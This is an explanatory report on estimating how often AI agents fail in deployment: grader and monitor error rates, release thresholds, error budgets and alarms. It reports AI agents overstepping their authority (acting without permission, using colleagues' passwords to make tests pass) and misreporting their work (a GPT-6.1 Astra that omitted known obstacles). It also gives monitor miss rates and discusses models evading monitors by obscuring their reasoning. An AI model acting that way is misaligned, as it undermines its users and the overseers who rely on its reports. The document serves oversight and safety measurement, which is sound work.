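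One way to get known failures is to plant them. Anthropic has used both planted and real cases to test a classifier in Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, the classifier decides whether the agent may act without asking the user, so it is a monitor rather than a grader, but the same kinds of error rate apply to both.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic calls this figure "the honest number". The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside.

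That number comes from about nine missed actions, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged later. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

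The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter marks anything suspicious, and a slower stage then reviews what it marked, reasoning step by step. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. An operator who only wants to estimate a rate, and has enough people to check the extra flags, might prefer the filter alone.

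These error rates apply to single actions. If a harmless task contained 20 actions and the errors were independent, a 0.4% chance of a false alarm per action would mean that about 8% of harmless tasks had at least one. Specificity would fall from 99.6% per action to about 92% per task, so an operator who used the per-action figure to calculate a rate for tasks would get the wrong answer.

By August 2026, Anthropic had improved the classifier and tested it in other ways. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which they did not run. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. The table shows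 the miss rates and where the cases came from.

| Cases | Where they came from | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 overeager actions (March) | Real sessions in which someone refused or flagged the action | 17% |
| 1,000 attempts to leak data (March) | Generated for the test | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands (August) | Planted in front of paid testers | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks (August) | Inserted into real trajectories | 12% before improvements, 7% after |

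Part of the improvement against Apollo's attacks came on a set that Anthropic had never seen, which makes it more credible. Anthropic nevertheless warns readers not to treat 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because attackers designed those cases to be more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, reports a far worse result from an outside stress test, in which auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%). That figure needs checking against the original study before anyone relies on it, but it would not contradict Anthropic's numbers, because recall depends on the cases tested and these were different.

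Planted cases are useful because the operator knows exactly how many there are, but they cover only failures that somebody has thought of. A grader that catches every planted password theft may still miss a kind of failure that nobody has described.

### Checking a monitor against reports from staff

OpenAI compared its monitor with failures that people had noticed independently. The monitor reviews the company's internal coding agents and is separate from the one OpenAI later built for very long runs. According to a March news report, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor covers more than 99.9% of these agents' traffic and reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the conversation, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls, assigns a category and a severity, and passes suspicious cases to people.

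In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level.

These figures put an upper limit on the monitor's false alarm rate. Even if "tens of millions" meant only ten million, and each conversation was one trajectory, there were at most 10 moderate alerts per 100,000 trajectories. Since every false alarm is also an alert, the monitor's specificity at that severity must be at least about 99.99%. The alerts don't limit the number of misses, because a monitor that missed nine out of ten failures could produce the same 1,000 alerts.

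OpenAI's main evidence on recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, and others they had not. The company says it can't yet confidently measure the share of failures the monitor misses on open-ended real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

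After the announcement, one reader objected that employee reports are a low bar and asked how OpenAI had checked the monitor against behaviour designed to escape it. The OpenAI researcher who shared the work replied that the model would have to come up with such behaviour itself. The researcher expected the monitor to detect the planning, because the models' reasoning currently seems easy to read and hard for them to control. Testing the monitor on models trained to obscure their reasoning was a high priority. Another reader doubted that a model would report on itself, and the researcher answered that several monitors, including older models, read every trajectory.

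The reply is reasonable for deliberate evasion, but the objection also applies to ordinary mistakes that no employee noticed. Testers caught 143 of Anthropic's 1,053 planted commands, and the classifier blocked all but 6 of those 143. A company that knew only about the failures people had caught would therefore estimate the classifier's recall at 96%. Its recall was 89% on all the planted commands and 88% on the 910 that people had approved. People tend to catch cases that are also easy for a classifier to catch, so recall measured only on the failures they report overstates how well the classifier works.

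The gap was modest in that study because every command was clearly dangerous. It could be much wider for subtle failures, and checking against reports would not reveal it.

### Human labels and categories that the grader lacks

People can count a grader's misses directly if they read everything in a batch, including what the grader passed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this in *Catching One in Five* for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, using program-generated conversations. In one batch, reviewers found 9 recurring problems, of which the automated release gate had caught 2. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had flagged none.

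The language model behind the grader had detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or the order confirmation step. But its scoring form offered only three categories: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. It marked 113 of the 114 under tone of voice, including cases in which a customer mentions a dairy allergy midway through the conversation and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. None of the three scores could affect the gate anyway, because its designers had connected it only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks.

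If a gate never flags a certain kind of failure, it reports zero whether that failure is rare or common, so no formula, including the Rogan–Gladen correction, can recover the true rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that automated grading can guard against known faults coming back but can't replace human review.

Human readers also make mistakes. In a third batch, a second reviewer tried to refute each of 147 suspected problems, and only 85 survived. People also become less vigilant as they work. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approving commands while trying to finish a task is different from reading trajectories as a job, but an operator should still plant known failures among the trajectories its labellers read. Labelling a random sample of unflagged traffic can reveal any kind of miss that the readers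 recognise, but it will find very few when failures are rare.

### Looking for failures that nobody has named

OpenAI has also searched for unknown failures by looking at how users react. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes language models that read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Without being given a list of failures, the models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens and then judge whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change. They group the problems they find, and people can turn a recurring group into a new test or rule.

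In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The code looked fine until the user ran it and complained that their data was gone. A grader that read only ChatGPT's answer would probably have passed it.

Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. That makes them a good place to look for failures, but the finding is little help in estimating the overall rate, because most users who suffer no visible harm have no reason to complain. The method is weakest when a failure pleases the user. A developer whose test finally passes will probably thank the coding agent, even if the agent used a colleague's password to make it pass. Users also have little to react to when an agent works alone for six hours, until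 it finishes.

Sheahan found that newer graders did better on a test set of ordinary and problematic conversations, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. But larger graders did no better in the phone-agent study, so operators have to test each candidate grader on their own kind of traffic.

### When the grader or the agent changes

Even a well-tested grader eventually gets replaced. In the invented example, a new grader with the same recall but a specificity of 99.8% would raise the number of flags from 108 to 208 per 100,000. On a chart of raw flags, the agent would seem to become almost twice as bad overnight, although its behaviour had not changed.

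An operator also cannot assume that a newer grader will be stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three openly available models on the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on examples constructed for the test, but on ordinary proposals the difference could have been chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still distinguished between them. If someone had used the scores to pick the top 30% of proposals, changing versions would have changed 59% of that selection.

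When a grader changes, the remedy depends on how the scores change. If all scores move by a similar amount, the operator can convert old scores into new ones. If the ranking of cases changes, a conversion can't restore it, so the operator has to grade the old cases again. If the new grader gives nearly every case the same score, the operator should not use it. Zhang and Yang propose identifying the kind of change beforehand with about 200 grader calls on a fixed set of examples. They studied research proposals rather than agents, and 200 calls would reveal a grader that scores nearly everything the same but could not distinguish a specificity of 99.9% from one of 99.8%. For rare failures, the operator can run both graders on the same month of traffic and have people read the cases where the graders disagree.

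Providers sometimes update the model behind a grader without the operator's knowledge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of items with human labels and having the current grader rescore some of them at regular intervals. Since the items never change, any shift in their scores must come from the grader. In tests on ratings of chatbot answers, this method detected a real model update in all 60 runs and never attributed it to a change in the product. The usual practice of repeating a statistical test on a rolling window raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

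A fixed set can't show whether the grader is equally accurate on a new version of the agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured recall plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction, for graders of exam answers. On biology questions, this value was 0.18 when Gemma 4 graded one model's answers and 0.53 when it graded another's. Using the same correction for both models could give a confident result in favour of the worse one. In simulations where models differed this much, a shared correction made the comparison less accurate than using the raw scores.

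Agent trajectories differ from exam answers, but the error would have the same cause. A new version of the coding agent may write shorter reports, use unfamiliar tools or fail in ways the grader is more likely to miss, especially if its developers trained it against that grader's verdicts. The operator needs human labels for the new version's trajectories before comparing the two versions' corrected rates, but hardly any exist on the day of release.

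## How is the threshold chosen?

An operator who has a reliable estimate of the failure rate still has to decide what rate is too high. "Threshold" can mean either the score above which a monitor blocks a single action, such as a command that would delete a folder, or the failure rate above which the operator stops the whole deployment. The two thresholds come from different calculations, and choosing one well doesn't determine the other.

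### When to block a single action

Suppose a monitor reads each action that the coding agent is about to take and estimates the probability p that the action would cause harm. Blocking a harmless action has a cost, c, such as a developer's lost time. Letting a harmful action through causes a loss, L. If the monitor blocks, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c, because the block is a mistake only when the action was harmless. If it allows the action, the expected cost is p × L. Blocking is cheaper when

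p × L > (1 − p) × c

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (c + L) > c, so the monitor should block when

p > c ÷ (c + L)

If harm is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block (c = 1 and L = 10,000), the cut-off is 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.0001. The monitor should then block an action with a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing harm, although 4,999 out of 5,000 such blocks would be mistakes.

Low precision alone therefore does not justify switching a monitor off. Only about 7% of the invented grader's flags were correct. If a monitor's flags on single actions were equally precise, the probability that a flagged action was harmful would still be about 700 times the cut-off. The cut-off is higher for less severe harms. For a stray file read with L = 20, it is about 5%, so the same flag would barely justify a block.

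The rule also requires p to be a real probability, but a language model's output of "0.3" may not correspond to a 30% risk. Rabanser and colleagues check agents' stated confidence by grouping tasks with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its actual success rate. This check is hard near a cut-off of 0.0001, because 10,000 actions at that risk would contain only one harmful action on average. An operator would need to label several hundred thousand actions to do it. Measuring the precision of the monitor's flags is much easier and is often enough to decide whether to act on them.

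Many agents can also ask the user before acting. Suppose a question is a tenth as bad as a wrong block (r = 0.1) and the user always decides correctly. Asking is then better than allowing when p is above r ÷ L, or 0.00001, and better than blocking when p is below 1 − r ÷ c, or 0.9. The agent should therefore ask about almost every doubtful action and block outright only when harm is nearly certain. Real users are less reliable. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests, and asking such users is hardly safer than allowing the action.

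Even a perfect blocking rule doesn't limit total harm. If the coding agent takes 20 actions in each of its 1,000,000 monthly tasks, it takes 20 million actions a month. If each action had a risk of harm just under 0.0001, the monitor would be right to allow them all, but the operator should still expect nearly 2,000 harmful actions a month. The operator uses the second threshold to decide whether the agent should be running at all, since the blocking rule only compares blocking an action with allowing it.

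### No worse than the previous release

Operators can set a limit for the whole deployment in at least four ways, which give very different results for the same agent. In the invented example, a critical failure, such as damage the owner can't undo, occurs in 10 of every 100,000 tasks, or 100 times a month.

The simplest limit is the previous version's rate. The next version can be released if it has no more than 10 critical failures per 100,000 tasks. The operator already has the comparison figure and doesn't have to estimate the cost of a lost database. AI developers routinely make comparisons like this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of test tasks that the company tracks across model generations to find regressions. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which operates desktop software, it reported that the model was more likely than its predecessor to stay within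 scope, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

If the starting failure rate was too high, a relative limit allows it to stay too high. If 100 critical failures a month were too many last year, they are still too many, and the same failure rate will produce 200 a month if usage doubles. Small increases also add up. If an operator lets each release have a failure rate up to 10% higher than the last one's, to allow for noise, the rate could double in eight releases without breaking the rule. Comparing each release with a fixed early version prevents this.

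The comparison also depends on the work staying the same. OpenAI notes that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models in production. If a better coding agent attracts harder jobs, its failure rate may rise even though it would do better than its predecessor on the old ones. Test scores have a related problem. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's risks, reported results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi took this as a sign of losing ground, because he expects alignment to get harder and such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

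### A ceiling on expected harm

An operator can instead decide how much harm to accept and work backwards. Expected harm is the failure rate times the number of tasks times the average loss per failure, so

highest acceptable rate = ceiling ÷ (tasks × average loss)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator accepts an expected loss of $100,000 a month and that a critical failure costs $20,000 on average. The operator can then accept five critical failures a month, and the current agent has twenty times as many. At 1,000,000 tasks a month, the limit is 0.5 critical failures per 100,000 tasks. If usage doubles, the permitted rate halves, whereas a threshold based on the previous release would not tighten as usage grows.

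The average loss is hard to estimate because a few failures can account for much of it. If 99 critical failures cost $10,000 each and the hundredth costs $1,000,000, the average is $19,900. An operator who had seen only the $10,000 failures would set the limit about twice as high as the true average justifies. The limit also depends on whose losses the operator counts. A company that counted only the compensation it pays would leave out customers' lost work and any damage to outsiders, so it would allow more failures.

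Despite these uncertainties, this is the only one of the four methods that links the limit to the damage. It also requires the operator to write down assumptions that others can dispute.

### Targets from aviation and industrial safety

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is an attractive standard to borrow. If the coding agent's tasks take 15 minutes on average, its 1,000,000 tasks a month add up to 250,000 hours. At aviation's rate, the operator could expect one catastrophe every 4,000 months, or about 333 years. In the earlier hypothetical example, the agent destroys production data once in 5,000,000 tasks, which is 800 times the target rate.

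Comparing an AI agent with aviation's strictest safety target is unfair in one respect, because that target applies to catastrophes, which in aviation usually means a lost aircraft and many deaths. Aviation sets explicit probabilities for each tier of risk, with looser targets for less severe failures. An operator who adopts the strictest target also has to adopt aviation's definition of a catastrophe.

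Aviation's evidence is even harder to apply to AI agents. Aircraft engineers can argue for a rate of one in a billion because they know how often components fail, duplicate the important ones and keep the certified design stable. A new version of a coding agent may arrive every few weeks, and nobody has failure data for its parts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes adopting only the form of argument, the safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI treats this as a long-term aim and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

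IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, looks more attainable. The strictest of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) is SIL 4. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as a dangerous failure probability of 1 in 100,000, but for equipment that acts only when needed, that is the strict end of a band that extends to 1 in 10,000. Equipment that works continuously has a separate hourly scale. If each task counted as one occasion when the equipment is needed, and the operator chose the strict end, the coding agent could have 1 critical failure per 100,000 tasks.

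That calculation misapplies the standard, because a SIL applies to a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, and limits the probability that it fails when needed. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is the monitor that should stop it. A monitor with a recall of 80% fails on 20% of the occasions when it is needed, while even SIL 1, the least strict level, allows no more than 10%. The classifier in Claude Code missed 17% of real overeager actions in Anthropic's March test, so it would not have reached SIL 1 either. The standard also requires particular development methods for software, so a low failure count alone would not earn a rating.

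### What the operator can measure

A limit is useful as a release gate only if the operator can tell when the agent has crossed it. If the monthly sample of 10,000 tasks contains no critical failures, the operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 30 per 100,000. If the agent failed at the harm ceiling of 0.5 per 100,000, the sample would contain a critical failure in about one month out of twenty.

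The operator can measure lower rates by running a monitor over all 1,000,000 tasks and having people check every flag. If the monitor's recall is 80%, a month without a confirmed failure rules out rates above about 0.4 per 100,000. If the operator has overestimated recall, the true rate could be higher than that.

Setting the limit at the lowest measurable rate lets the operator enforce it, but the limit then depends on the budget for reading trajectories rather than on harm. An operator who saved money by reading fewer trajectories would get a looser limit.

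The table compares the results for the coding agent, whose current rate is 10 critical failures per 100,000 tasks. All the agent's figures are invented.

| Basis of the limit | Critical failures allowed per 100,000 tasks | Allowed per month | Does the current version pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate a sample of 10,000 can rule out | 30 | 300 | Yes |
| Previous release | 10 | 100 | Yes, by definition |
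| SIL 4, counting each task as one occasion | 1 | 10 | No |
| Ceiling of $100,000 on expected monthly harm | 0.5 | 5 | No |
| Lowest rate that monitoring all traffic can rule out | 0.4 | 4 | No |
| Aviation's target for catastrophes | 0.000025 | 0.00025 | No |

The strictest limit is more than a million times lower than the loosest, so readers learn very little from a published threshold unless the operator also explains how it was chosen. For this agent, the harm ceiling is the most defensible limit. Comparing the agent with the previous release is a useful extra check because it can catch a decline that still leaves the agent under the ceiling. The operator could enforce a ceiling of 0.5 with full monitoring, but the monthly sample is far too small for that. Aviation's target is too low to measure in production at all, so the operator would have to pursue it in other ways, such as giving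 the agent no permission to delete production data.

### One error budget for every kind of failure

The limits in the table cover only critical failures. The CASE framework of Telukunta and colleagues instead has one error budget for everything an agent does wrong, including hallucinated actions, cost overruns, and scope violations.

The framework lets the operator decide how much autonomy the agent gets at each level of remaining budget, as long as more budget never means less autonomy. Suppose the coding agent has a budget of 1,000 failures a month. While more than half remains, it may install packages and run commands without asking. Below half, it has to ask first, and when the budget runs out, a person must approve every change.

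The single pool is the weak point, as an invented example shows.

| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overruns | 700 | 100 |
| Uses of other people's credentials | 10 | 60 |
| Budget remaining out of 1,000 | 290 | 840 |
| Agent's freedom | Has to ask first | Works without asking |

The agent misused credentials six times as often in February, but it gained more freedom because engineers had fixed an unrelated cost problem. The framework also sends alerts about severe events straight to an accountable executive, and automatic "circuit breakers" stop and isolate an agent that breaks a fixed rule. Neither protection is part of the budget formula, so an operator who adopted only the formula would have nothing to prevent an improvement in one area from offsetting worse behaviour in another.

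A deeper objection is that any budget for severe harm treats some of it as acceptable. Reliability engineers expect teams to spend their error budget, since an unspent budget means the team could have released new features faster. Nobody would want a team to take more risks with an agent because its monthly budget still allowed two destroyed databases.

One can answer that an operator who runs an agent with any risk of severe harm has already accepted some of that risk, and that writing the amount down lets customers and regulators challenge it. This is a good reason to set a limit, but not to treat it as an allowance to use up. To avoid that, the operator can give each severity tier its own budget and act immediately whenever one of the worst events occurs. Here is an invented example for the coding agent.

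| Tier | Monthly limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: the agent only read something | 750 | Engineers fix the most common causes before adding features |
| Serious: the owner can undo the effect | 150 | The agent asks before it uses credentials or the network |
| Critical: the owner cannot undo the effect, or customer data got out | 5 | People investigate every case, and a sixth case withdraws the version |
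| Destroyed production data or an attack on an outsider | No budget | The first confirmed case pauses the capability involved |

A drop in cost overruns can no longer offset stolen credentials. The events in the last row can still happen. At one destroyed database in 5,000,000 tasks, the operator should expect a pause about every five months on average. One event is little evidence of the underlying rate, but investigating it may reveal a cause that the operator can remove before it does more damage. The operator should also decide in advance what ends the pause, because waiting customers will create pressure to accept any explanation.

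The top severity tier has to be narrow. If every critical failure triggered a pause, the current version, which has 100 such failures a month, would be paused more than three times a day. Triggers also give the product team a reason to classify an event one tier lower, so someone outside the team should assign the severity.

### What frontier developers and laws use instead

Developers of the most capable models mostly set thresholds on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Nine define capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Most of the policies rely on descriptions and judgement. Microsoft, for example, argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science of risk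 assessment is young. xAI and Magic rely much more on quantitative benchmarks.

Capability tests assess whether a model could cause severe harm, while a safety indicator measures how often a deployed agent actually misbehaves. Capability is the practical choice for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there is no rate to compute and the decision has to come before release. It is much less useful to a company that wants to know whether its coding agent too often uses passwords it wasn't given.

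OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyber offence into three tiers. Before deploying a model, OpenAI tests it against scores, set in advance, that indicate it may have reached a new tier. Experts then examine the evidence further, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment". If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having done so. It doesn't deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels.

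In this framework, OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage to which a model materially contributed. The framework therefore gives the size of the loss for a harm ceiling, but it sets no acceptable rate for such incidents. Its tiers for loss of control, which concern a model's autonomy, deception and potential for unauthorised action, come closest to what a safety indicator measures, but OpenAI calls most of them exploratory.

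Crossing a capability threshold usually leads to more safeguards but doesn't necessarily prevent a release. At OpenAI, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.1 Terra also meets the threshold and is available to paying ChatGPT users.

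Rules in Europe and California also base thresholds on capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies may add a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) and risk estimates, so they could include a production failure rate but don't have to. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

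After release, single incidents matter more than rates. Under its framework, OpenAI examines each safety incident to determine whether it must report it under any law, including California's rules on "critical safety incidents". It may learn of incidents from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also relies on a count of incidents. The state's attorney general cited 80 that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

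With incident rules, nobody needs to agree on a denominator or correct for a grader's errors, and a good average can't hide a rare disaster. But incident counts rise with usage and better monitoring, so a company that looks harder for failures will seem worse than one that doesn't. Staying within an internal error budget is unlikely to remove the coding agent operator's duty to report a serious incident.

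### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

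Unauthorised actions and false reports are both candidates for a safety indicator. The decision also seems to have involved a comparison with the previous release. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but it doesn't identify the evaluations.

The model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it also sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. This is the same choice between c and L. An agent that stops too readily wastes its user's time, but one that pushes through every obstacle will eventually bypass a deliberate restriction. Jain said the right balance was hard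 to find.

OpenAI cancelled a planned launch the day before its developer conference and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, in mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the case as an example of holding a model back to meet safety standards, and describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of development and deployment.

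OpenAI does not appear to have published the two scores that were worse or a numerical threshold for the decision. The evidence came from internal tests before release, so this was not a production indicator crossing a limit. OpenAI has since said that its deployment decisions draw on much more than fixed-test scores, including observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing.

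OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though, according to the system card that thezvi quotes, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A similar problem was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have judged the decline small enough to accept, or other evidence may have outweighed it. A strict rule of "no worse than the previous release" on every measure would have stopped GPT-6.2 as well, so OpenAI evidently applied a looser rule. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard in November that GPT-6.1 had missed in September.

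## How fast can an alarm react without raising too many false alarms?

An operator can't tell immediately when the agent has crossed even a clear limit, because the number of failures varies by chance from month to month. An alarm that goes off after a few extra failures will often be false, but waiting for stronger evidence lets the failures continue.

### How much a count varies by chance

Suppose the coding agent's operator sends 100,000 tasks a month, a tenth of its traffic, to a new version. Serious failures, such as using another developer's password, occur in 20 of every 100,000 tasks. Suppose also that the grader makes no mistakes. These figures are invented, like all later figures for the coding agent.

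If failures are rare and independent, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Its standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically stray from the average, is the square root of the expected count:

√20 ≈ 4.5

A month with 27 failures is 35% above the average of 20, but only about 1.6 standard deviations above it. Even if nothing has changed, about 8% of months, or roughly one a year, will have 27 or more failures. A drop to 13 is similarly weak evidence of a change. Across all 1,000,000 tasks, the operator would expect 200 failures with a standard deviation of 14, so a 35% rise would be five standard deviations above the average and very hard to explain by chance.

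Hospitals have the same difficulty with small numbers. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the example of a hospital that treats seven patients when 1.25% of cases go wrong. The chance of seeing no failures is 92%, and it is still 84% if the odds of failure double.

### How many tasks a staged release needs

In a staged release, also known as a canary test, the operator randomly assigns some users to the new version and compares them with users of the old one. The number of tasks required depends on the failure rates to be distinguished (p₁ and p₂), the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real rise of that size. For two groups of equal size, or "arms", the usual approximation is

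tasks per arm = (z₁ + z₂)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. To detect a doubling from 20 to 40 failures per 100,000, each arm needs

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.0006 ÷ 0.0002² ≈ 93,000 tasks

The next table shows how long the new version would take, at 100,000 tasks a month, to handle enough tasks for the same 80% power.

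| Failures per 100,000 | False-alarm rate | Tasks per arm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 40 | 5% | 93,000 | 28 days |
| 20 → 40 | 20% | 42,500 | 13 days |
| 20 → 24 | 5% | 1,700,000 | 17 months |

Detecting a 20% rise takes about 18 times as many tasks as detecting a doubling. If new versions arrive every few weeks, the operator will almost never detect a 20% rise within a single release, which is another reason to compare each version with a fixed early one.

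A 20% false-alarm rate means halting one good release in five. That may be acceptable if a pause causes little disruption and the failures are serious. The operator can also use all of the remaining 900,000 tasks as the comparison group, so that the new version needs to run only about 65,000 tasks, which takes 20 days.

If the new version is twice as bad, its users will experience about 19 extra serious failures over 93,000 tasks. Sending it less traffic doesn't reduce that number, because the test still needs the same number of tasks and just takes longer. A small rollout helps much more against a sudden breakdown. In an example from Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a total outage uses up the monthly error budget of a 99.999% objective in 26 seconds, but if the faulty change has reached only 1% of users, engineers have 43 minutes before the budget runs out.

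### Burn-rate alerts

Reliability engineers often base alarms on how quickly a service is using up its error budget. Google introduces this method by showing how simpler rules fail. For a 99.9% objective over 30 days, one such rule sends an alert whenever at least 0.1% of requests failed in the last ten minutes. It detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but a team could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its objective. Averaging over 36 hours makes alerts more meaningful, but the alert keeps firing for 36 hours after a total outage. Another rule sends an alert only once the error rate has stayed high for ten minutes. The timer restarts whenever the rate dips, so a service that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten would never trigger the alert.

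Google's solution uses the burn rate, which is the current failure rate divided by the rate that the objective allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so one hour at a burn rate of 14.4 uses

14.4 × 1 ÷ 720 = 2% of the budget

At that pace, the whole budget lasts 50 hours. Google recommends these rules as a starting point:

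| Burn rate | Long window | Budget used in the long window | Short window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 2% | 5 minutes | Page an engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 5% | 30 minutes | Page an engineer |
| 3 | 24 hours | 10% | 2 hours | Open a ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 10% | 6 hours | Open a ticket |

An alert fires only when the burn rate is above the limit in both windows. The long window shows that the service has lost enough of its budget to matter. The short window shows that the problem is still going on, so the alert stops soon after engineers fix the problem. The one-hour rule responds quickly to severe problems, while the three-day rule catches mild ones that would otherwise use up the budget unnoticed. OpenSearch's monitoring product offers this type of alert.

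Burn-rate alerting breaks down when failures are rare. If the objective allows one failure in 30 days, a single failure uses the whole budget, which is a burn rate of 720 when measured over one hour. It also exceeds the limits for all the longer windows. The engineer who gets the page learns that one failure happened, but not whether the agent has become worse.

Google describes a similar problem for a service that receives ten requests an hour. Under a 99.9% objective, one failed request produces a burn rate of 100 (the chapter says 1,000, which doesn't match its other figures) and uses 13.9% of the error budget. Google's suggestions include generating artificial traffic, combining small services and lowering the objective. None of these works well for agent safety. Artificial tasks may not provoke the failures that matter, and their successes can hide failures among real users. Combining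 indicators has the same weakness as using a single error budget for every kind of failure, and a lower objective permits more harm.

### Alarms for sparse failures

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of excess failures. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, use it to detect disease outbreaks. Adapted to daily counts, the update rule is

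new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's failures − k)

The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit, h. The value of k lies between the normal and worrying daily counts, and the standard choice is their difference divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. For a doubling from 0.67 to 1.33 failures a day, that gives 0.96, or roughly 1. Each day, the operator therefore adds that day's failures to the total, subtracts one, and replaces any negative result with zero. Because the total can't fall below zero, a good month can't hide a later decline.

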